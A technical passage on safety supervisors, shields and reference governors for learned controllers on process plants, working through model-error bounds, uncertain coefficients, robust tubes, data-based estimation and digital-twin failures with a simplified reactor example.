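$$R - R_{\text{s}} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\bar\delta}\;\cdot\;\epsilon\;\cdot\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and $\bar\delta$ limits how far the supervisor changes the distribution of actions in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof first shows that the action probabilities can differ by at most $\sqrt{\bar\delta/2}$, then uses a standard result to bound the resulting loss in return.

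The bound shows that a supervisor that makes only small changes reduces performance only slightly, but like the bound for Constrained Policy Optimization, it is too loose to be useful on a plant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about $14{,}000\,\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\delta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, even with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is informative only when $\bar\delta$ is below about 0.005.

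The assumption that $\bar\delta$ is finite is a more serious problem. If a policy draws its actions from a continuous distribution and the supervisor replaces them with a single deterministic action, the divergence is infinite. Jun and Joa derive their filter by treating its planned trajectory as slightly random and letting the randomness shrink to zero. As it shrinks, the divergence between the plan and the policy's candidates grows without bound. The theorem therefore does not cover a supervisor that outputs a single corrected action, unless the policy and the filter both keep some randomness.

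In the parking tests, returns fell from 528 without a filter to between 186 and 382 with one. The unfiltered figure comes from a car park without obstacles, so part of the drop comes from driving around obstacles, which any safe policy would have to do.

### From flying robots to process plants

Most of these experiments use simulated robots and give the supervisor their exact equations. On a process plant with an identified model, the supervisor would need a margin for forecast errors, which would shrink the safe set. The real drone is the only physical system with an identified model in these experiments, and it needed an action every 0.04 seconds.

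The robot tasks also require the supervisor to intervene unusually often. The loop, the lane-keeping path and the figure of eight all leave the permitted region, so it has to intervene in every run. A reactor with a setpoint well inside its limits might need few corrections, and adding the supervisor after training would then reduce performance only slightly. A plant that is most profitable at a temperature limit is much more like the quadrotor under its ceiling.

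*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives some evidence on this point from a simulated distillation column. The controller is a large language model that writes new purity setpoints every five minutes. Because it did not learn to control the column by reinforcement learning, the experiment cannot show whether a policy should train through its supervisor.

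The supervisor, which Rosenthal calls a gate, copies the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed setpoints. If the forecast breaks any of nine limits, the gate keeps the last setpoints it accepted. Because the gate uses a copy of the column, its model is essentially exact, apart from changes in the feed after the forecast begins.

In the first test, the gate blocked none of 120 proposals at the normal operating point. It blocked 23 and 25 of 120 at two other operating points, where the language model tended to abandon the purity target. The gate improved performance as well as safety at those two points. The worst accumulated purity errors fell from 11.46 to 0.774 and from 9.48 to 0.604, although the error under linear predictive control was lower, at about 0.38. The gate stopped the column from drifting further but did not bring it back to its target.

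In a larger test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred where the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. One otherwise well-behaved operating point became unusable because the gate blocked the first proposal. Numerical errors of about $10^{-8}$ in the starting state counted as violations, so Rosenthal had to add a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Training a policy through this gate would not have made that operating point usable, because the gate left no room for normal operation there. The engineer would have to move the purity target away from the limit or reconsider whether the supervisor should enforce that limit.

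## How accurate the process model must be

How accurate the supervisor's forecasts must be depends on how much the actuators can correct in one step. The simplified reactor shows why. Its model now includes an error term,

$$x(k+1) = 1.1\,x(k) + 0.5\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad |u| \le 2, \qquad |w| \le d,$$

where $w$ is everything that the model leaves out and $d$ is the model error bound. Full cooling lowers the next temperature by 1 K, but an unfavourable error can cancel up to $d$ of that. To hold the reactor steady, the supervisor needs

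$$1.1\,x - 1 + d \le x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \le 10\,(1 - d).$$

An error of at most 0.3 K therefore uses up 30% of the available cooling, which shrinks the safe set by the same proportion, from 10 K to 7 K.

When $d = 1$, the reactor is not safe even at its operating point, although the formula gives zero, which implies that this one point is safe. An error of 1 K raises the temperature 1 K above that point, and if the error repeats, it cancels the full cooling at every step. The deviation then grows by 10% a step and passes the 12 K limit 27 steps later. Because the supervisor chooses the coolant setting before the error occurs, the safe set must be wide enough to absorb one error. This requires $d \le 10(1-d)$, so no safe set exists once $d$ exceeds about 0.91 K.

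Allowing for model error also makes the supervisor correct more actions. With the reactor at 6.5 K and a proposed action of +1, an exact model forecasts 7.65 K and the supervisor leaves the action unchanged. With $d = 0.3$, the supervisor cuts the action to −0.9.

A process that settles by itself can tolerate much larger model errors. The stable version of the reactor, with a factor of 0.9 and a limit of 8 K, tolerates errors of up to 1.8 K without losing any of its permitted range, because full cooling at 8 K brings the forecast down to 6.2 K. The stirred tank reactor has less room for error. Its coldest coolant lowers the temperature by just under 4 K in one step, so the 2.5 K error bound assumed earlier takes up nearly two-thirds of the cooling.

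All this assumes the bound is true. Suppose the supervisor uses the factor 1.1 with no allowance for error, but the real factor is 1.15. The true safe set then extends only to $1/0.15 = 6.67$ K, while the supervisor accepts temperatures up to 10 K. At 8 K it allows full heating because it forecasts 9.8 K, but the reactor reaches 10.2 K. The supervisor then switches to full cooling, but the temperature still climbs to 10.7, 11.3 and then 12.04 K.

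### What else the guarantee assumes

Even with a perfect forecast equation, safety depends on other assumptions. The table lists them and shows how the failure of each one affects a simplified reactor that otherwise matches its model.

| Assumption | How it can fail on a plant | Effect on the simplified reactor |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor knows the state | A thermometer drifts, or software has to estimate a concentration | The thermometer reads 9.5 K at a true 10 K. The usual correction to −0.9 then leads to 10.55 K |
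| The plant does not change | Deposits build up in the cooling jacket (fouling) | A 10% loss of heat transfer shrinks the safe set to 6 K |
| The actuators deliver the commanded input | The chiller cannot keep up on a hot day | With 1.5 K of cooling instead of 2 K, the safe set shrinks to 7.5 K |
| The delay is known | Coolant takes time to travel through a long pipe | At 9.5 K, an order of −0.9 arrives one step late. With the coolant still at 0, the reactor reaches 10.45 K |
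| The plant starts in the safe set | Operators switch on the supervisor during an upset | From 11 K, no permitted action prevents a violation |

Fouling makes the reactor less stable and also weakens the coolant's effect. The coolant removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and the mixture, so the model is the sum of $1.6x$ from the reaction and $0.5(u - x)$ from the jacket. A 10% loss of heat transfer reduces 0.5 to 0.45, and the model becomes $1.15x + 0.45u$. The figure of 6 K for fouling assumes that operators have already lowered the coolant's usual temperature to hold the operating point, and can still raise or lower the coolant temperature by 2 K from there.

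As a catalyst ages, the reaction slows and the reactor becomes easier to control. Replacing the catalyst is dangerous because a process model fitted to data from the old one underestimates how strongly the reactor now heats itself.

Known imperfections do much less harm than unknown ones. If engineers know that the thermometer can be 0.5 K off, the supervisor can treat a reading of 9.5 K as 10 K and order full cooling. If they know the delay, they can include in the state any orders that have been sent but have not yet arrived.

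### Linearisation error

The error of a linearised model grows with distance from the operating point, so engineers can't choose a bound on that error until they know which states the reactor will reach. But the states the supervisor allows it to reach depend on the bound.

Suppose the linearisation error is at most $0.003x^2$. The largest error within the 12 K limit is then 0.43 K, and using that bound everywhere gives a safe set that extends to 5.68 K. This set is valid but smaller than necessary, because the error within it never exceeds 0.097 K. Using 0.097 K as the bound extends the set to 9.03 K, but the larger set is not safe. The error at 9.03 K can reach 0.24 K, so even full cooling could leave the reactor at 9.18 K, outside the set.

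Engineers have to solve for the bound and the set together:

$$1.1\,s - 1 + 0.003\,s^2 = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \approx 8.05.$$

With more states there is rarely such a formula, but the region covered by the bound must still contain the whole safe set.

Using several linear models instead of one can reduce the error. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a supervisor for systems whose linear equations change from one region of states to another. A reactor could have one linear model for each temperature band, and each model would have a smaller error within its band.

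### Uncertain coefficients

The same supervisor handles errors in the coefficients. Engineers specify extreme versions of $A$ and $B$, and the real plant may behave like any mixture of them, even one that changes from step to step. The supervisor only has to check that an action keeps the next state in the safe set under every extreme version. The next state is then in the safe set under every mixture too, because it depends linearly on the mixture's proportions.

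If the simplified reactor's factor lies between 1.05 and 1.15, this method gives a safe set of 6.67 K. Engineers could instead fix the factor at 1.1 and treat the difference as an additive error of up to $0.05 \times 12 = 0.6$ K, but this would reduce the safe set to 4 K. Li and colleagues argue for treating coefficient errors separately for this reason. On a reactor with one state, solving for the additive bound and the safe set together also gives 6.67 K, but with several states, a single additive bound still loses information about how the errors in different variables are connected.

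### Tubes and tightened limits

A predictive safety filter plans many steps ahead, so its forecast errors accumulate. With $d = 0.3$, the simplified reactor's forecast can be wrong by 0.3 K after one step, 4.8 K after ten and 17 K after twenty, so no twenty-step plan could satisfy a 12 K limit.

The usual remedy is to plan on the assumption that a simple controller will correct deviations as they appear. If $z$ is the planned temperature and $v$ the planned coolant setting, the coolant actually follows

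$$u = v - 0.4\,(x - z).$$

Any deviation from the planned temperature shrinks by 10% per step, while new errors add at most 0.3 K per step, so the total deviation never exceeds 3 K. Engineers call the band of possible temperatures around the plan a *tube*.

To keep the whole tube within the limits, the filter tightens the limits on the plan. Towards the end of a long plan, the planned temperature has to stay within 9 K instead of 12 K. The corrections can need up to 1.2 K of coolant, so the planned coolant setting has to stay within 0.8 K. With that much cooling, the plan can hold a temperature deviation of at most 4 K. Adding the 3 K tube gives a safe set of 7 K, the same as before.

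### What plant data can establish

On most plants, the bounds have to come from recorded data. *Set-membership estimation* assumes a limit on the disturbances and keeps every coefficient value consistent with the data under that limit.

Suppose engineers know that the coolant coefficient is 0.5 and assume disturbances of at most 0.3 K. In one record, the reactor is at 6 K, the coolant is at −1, and the next temperature is 6.2 K, so the factor must lie between 1.067 and 1.167. In another, the reactor goes from 5 K to 4.7 K with the coolant at −2, which raises the lower end to 1.08. For the worst remaining factor and disturbance, the safe set extends to 4.2 K. Further records would narrow the range, but those from near the operating point help least. A record at 1 K leaves a range 0.6 wide, while one at 6 K leaves a range 0.1 wide. The most informative data therefore come from temperatures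 that cautious operators avoid.

If no factor fits all the records, the assumed limit on the disturbances was wrong. But a model that fits every record can still be badly wrong under a new policy.

Suppose all the records come from the old controller, $u = -0.4x$, and there were no disturbances, so the temperature went from $x$ to $0.9x$ at every step. A model with a factor of 1.0 and a coolant coefficient of 0.25 also gives $0.9x$ under that controller, so it fits the records perfectly. According to this model, every temperature up to 12 K is safe. If a new policy sets the coolant to +1 at 9 K, the model forecasts 9.25 K, but the reactor reaches 10.4 K and can't recover. The coolant setting in the records always changed in proportion to the temperature, so the two coefficients could not be estimated separately. Small random changes to the coolant setting would have made that possible.

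A long record without large errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the largest error in one day's 14,400 six-second steps is 0.3 K. If the errors are independent and conditions stay the same, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one step in 4,800 has a larger error, which still allows about three a day.

A check during operation may also sound the alarm too late. Suppose a supervisor uses a factor of 1.1, an error bound of 0.3 K and a safe set of 7 K on a reactor whose real factor is 1.15. At temperatures up to 6 K, the forecast error never exceeds 0.3 K, so every measurement is consistent with the bound. At 6 K the supervisor allows a coolant setting of +0.2 and forecasts 6.7 K, but the reactor reaches 7.0 K. The supervisor then orders full cooling and again forecasts 6.7 K, but the temperature rises to 7.05 K. This is the first measurement inconsistent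 with the bound, and the reactor has already left its true safe set of 6.67 K. Full cooling can only delay the violation, which comes about twenty steps later.

A learned policy makes such cases more likely than chance would. If the reactor is more profitable to run hot, and the model used in training under-predicts high temperatures, the hot region looks profitable and safe, so the policy learns to operate there. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

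### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

Some supervisors use a model that also estimates how uncertain each forecast is. A Gaussian process, for example, gives a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger where there are few data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) builds such a supervisor from data collected while the policy learns. At each step, the supervisor forecasts what would happen if the policy's action were taken and a fixed backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the region of likely states stays within the limits and ends in a set known to be safe. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately. At the end of training, the supervised policies broke no limits in any of the ten simulated tasks. Violations occurred early in training because the model's uncertainty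 estimates were still poor.

The guarantee is hard to apply to a process plant because it adds up the small probability of failure allowed at each step. Most of the experiments allowed one in 100,000. With six-second steps, the total reaches 100% in just under a week, after which the guarantee no longer limits the risk of failure. Goodall also describes tolerances that shrink over time so that their sum stays small. The supervisor would then depend on the probabilities of ever rarer errors, and no plant data could confirm those probabilities.

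The method also assumes that engineers already have the backup controller and its safe set, even though it treats the dynamics as unknown. On the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the controller came from linearising the simulator. The supervisor then overrode the policy at every step, and the robot earned exactly the bonus for staying upright.

Neural networks handle many variables and large amounts of data better. To estimate uncertainty, researchers train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and compare their forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) compute a tube for each network and accept a plan only if every tube stays within the limits. The networks first learn from data recorded under a safe but poorly performing controller. The method broke limits far less often than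 constrained reinforcement learning. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added a rough process model, which suggests that even approximate engineering knowledge is useful.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, object that this approach does not prevent plans from entering regions where the networks have too little data. Their filter also restricts plans to states and actions for which disagreement between the networks is small compared with the plant's ordinary noise. The permitted region grows as the policy gathers data.

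They also allow for the error made by linearising the networks along the plan. Its main term is

$$\frac{\ell}{2}\,(r_x + r_u)^2,$$

where $r_x$ is the largest half-width of the tube, $r_u$ is the largest correction by the feedback controller, and $\ell$ measures how quickly the model's slopes change. Doubling the width of the tube quadruples this error, which widens the tube further at the next step. On a strongly nonlinear process, a long plan may therefore soon have no room left within the limits.

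In a test with a simulated cart and pole, the computed tube contained all 100,000 runs, with the size of the noise and the constants in the error bound treated as known. For the comparison with other methods, Frauenknecht and colleagues left out the feedback controller and the allowance for linearisation error, which removed the formal guarantee. Their filter still had fewer violations than the one by Gronauer and colleagues.

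Agreement between networks can't reveal a change that is missing from all their training data. If they were all trained on data from a reactor with a clean cooling jacket, they will still agree on the forecast for a clean jacket after the jacket has fouled. The temperature and coolant setting resemble the training data, so the filter doesn't become more cautious.

### A governor that let the limit be broken

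*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) reports a supervisor that failed because of its model. The digital twin, a model that runs alongside a plant and updates itself from measurements, operates a 280 MW nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. A detailed physics simulator replaced the reactor because no such plant was available.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning plans the power output and the pump maintenance each month. A reference governor, which Dave and colleagues developed for this reactor, then adjusts the power targets to keep two pump flows above their minimums and a heat exchanger's outlet temperature below 890 K. The detailed simulator is too slow for the governor's forecasts, so the governor uses a *surrogate*, a faster model fitted to the simulator's output.

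In one demonstration, the requested power schedule would have taken the temperature above the 890 K limit. The governor lowered the targets until the surrogate predicted a temperature within the limit. But when Lim and colleagues ran the adjusted schedule in the detailed simulator, the temperature still exceeded the limit, because the surrogate had slightly under-predicted the temperature while the power was changing.

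The surrogate was accurate by the usual measure, with an average error in core power of less than 1% over a year, but its larger errors occurred during changes in power. A supervisor needs a bound on the largest error, and a yearly average dominated by steady operation is of little use in setting one. Lim and colleagues conclude that the surrogate is unsuitable for operation close to the limits.

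In another demonstration, Lim and colleagues simulated a fault in the steam generator, which changed the temperature of the salt returning to the heat exchanger. The original twin could not have detected the fault because it measured only core power, which the conventional controllers kept on target. They therefore added a measurement of the flow through one pump and retrained the surrogate on simulations that included such faults.

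The temperature still exceeded its limit several times. The governor could not have foreseen the violation at the start of the fault. The later ones occurred because the retrained surrogate under-predicted the temperature in the new conditions and the governor's set of admissible setpoints still came from earlier calculations. The governor had no allowance for error, and Lim and colleagues suggest adding one as a buffer on the limits. Engineers would have to base its size on the errors during power changes and faults.

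### Updating the model during operation

A model that keeps learning from measurements can follow slow changes such as fouling. But each update can also invalidate an earlier decision.

Suppose the simplified reactor is steady at 6 K under the existing controller, $u = -0.4x + 0.2v$, with a setpoint $v$ of 6 K, and the policy requests 9 K. New data then raise the estimated factor from 1.1 to 1.15. According to the new model, the present setpoint would take the reactor towards 12 K and require coolant 3.6 K colder than usual, which is impossible. The highest admissible setpoint is now 3.33 K, at which the temperature would settle at 6.67 K because this simple controller no longer brings the temperature to the setpoint. An ordinary reference governor can only keep the present setpoint or move it towards the request, so it can't lower the setpoint to 3.33 K.

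*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) addresses this problem with a controller that identifies a new linear model at every step. The controller is adaptive but doesn't use reinforcement learning. A reference governor uses the model to forecast the next 200 steps for many possible setpoints. Among the setpoints whose forecasts meet the limits, it picks the one closest to the requested setpoint. If none meets them, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violations.

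The governor enforced the limit in simulations of three systems without access to their true equations. One system was a fluid equation with 100 states, of which the controller measured only seven. At times during the two nonlinear tests, no setpoint met the predicted limits.

Oveissi and Goel don't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits or that an admissible setpoint will exist at the next step, and they leave the conditions for such a guarantee to future work. They also forecast as if the latest model were exact, with no margin for its error. Since the simulated systems did not change during the tests, the results don't show how well the governor would work on a plant that ages. An engineer who needs guaranteed safety today would do better to keep a fixed model with a cautious bound, and to change the model only after checking the new safe set.

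### When the simulator and the supervisor share a model

A supervisor can't catch the policy's mistakes when they come from a model the two share. Suppose the simulator and the supervisor both use a factor of 1.1, while the real factor is 1.15. Running the reactor hotter is more profitable, so the policy learns to hold it at 9.5 K. In the simulator, there are no violations and the supervisor never intervenes, but on the plant, the reactor can't recover once it passes 6.67 K.

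In the digital twin, the policy and the governor partly shared a model. The policy trained on a network fitted to the output of the governor's surrogate. That network predicted only power and pump wear, so the policy could not have learned about the temperature limit.

Engineers can reduce the risk by identifying the supervisor's model from separate plant data and by testing the policy and supervisor together on simulators with a range of coefficients. A simulator with a factor of 1.15 would have exposed the problem.

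Testing also depends on the simulator. For example, DEPLOY-RL, an assessment method by Jang and colleagues, counts a policy as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated scenarios, so an approved policy may still fail in one scenario out of twenty. The scenarios are drawn from a mixture of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. The method certifies that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and approved for deployment is at most 10%.

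The 10% is also a share of all the policies assessed, not just the approved ones. If the method approved only one policy in five, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In the tests, 4.4% of approved policies proved unsafe when conditions matched the specified ones. This rose to 7.2% when conditions differed by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

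The guarantee also assumes that the policy being assessed is typical of those the training process produces. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who trains fifty policies and submits the one with the best score violates this assumption. They recommend running an approved policy in shadow mode before it takes control, so that engineers can compare its proposals with the real plant.

### When no safe action exists

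A plant may still be recoverable when its supervisor finds no provably safe action. With an error bound of 0.3 K, the simplified reactor's safe set ends at 7 K. At 7.2 K, no action is safe for every error within that bound, but if the error is zero, full cooling brings the reactor back to 6.92 K. Above 10 K, full cooling cannot bring it back even without an error.

Between 7 and 10 K, it is therefore sensible to switch to the fallback controller. Predictive filters often continue with their last successful plan instead, as Gronauer and colleagues' filter does. If an error exceeded the bound, that plan's guarantee no longer holds, although the plan may still be the best option available.

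Another option is to use soft constraints, which let the solver exceed a limit in return for a penalty. The solver then always finds an action, which suits a limit on product purity. For a safety limit, it can create a violation that was avoidable. Suppose the reactor is at 9.5 K, the model is exact and the policy proposes +1. The hard constraint requires −0.9. If the supervisor instead minimises

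$$(u - 1)^2 + 10\,(\text{excess over 10 K})^2,$$

it chooses −0.36, and the reactor reaches 10.27 K, from which it can't recover. The supervisor should therefore try the hard constraint first and relax it only if there is no solution. Oveissi and Goel use this order.

Beyond 10 K, the separate trip system must stop the feed or use an emergency cooling supply, because no other options remain. Its threshold must leave enough time for the emergency action to work. With full cooling and no further errors, a reactor at 10.5 K passes its 12 K limit in 15 steps, and one at 11.5 K does so in only four.
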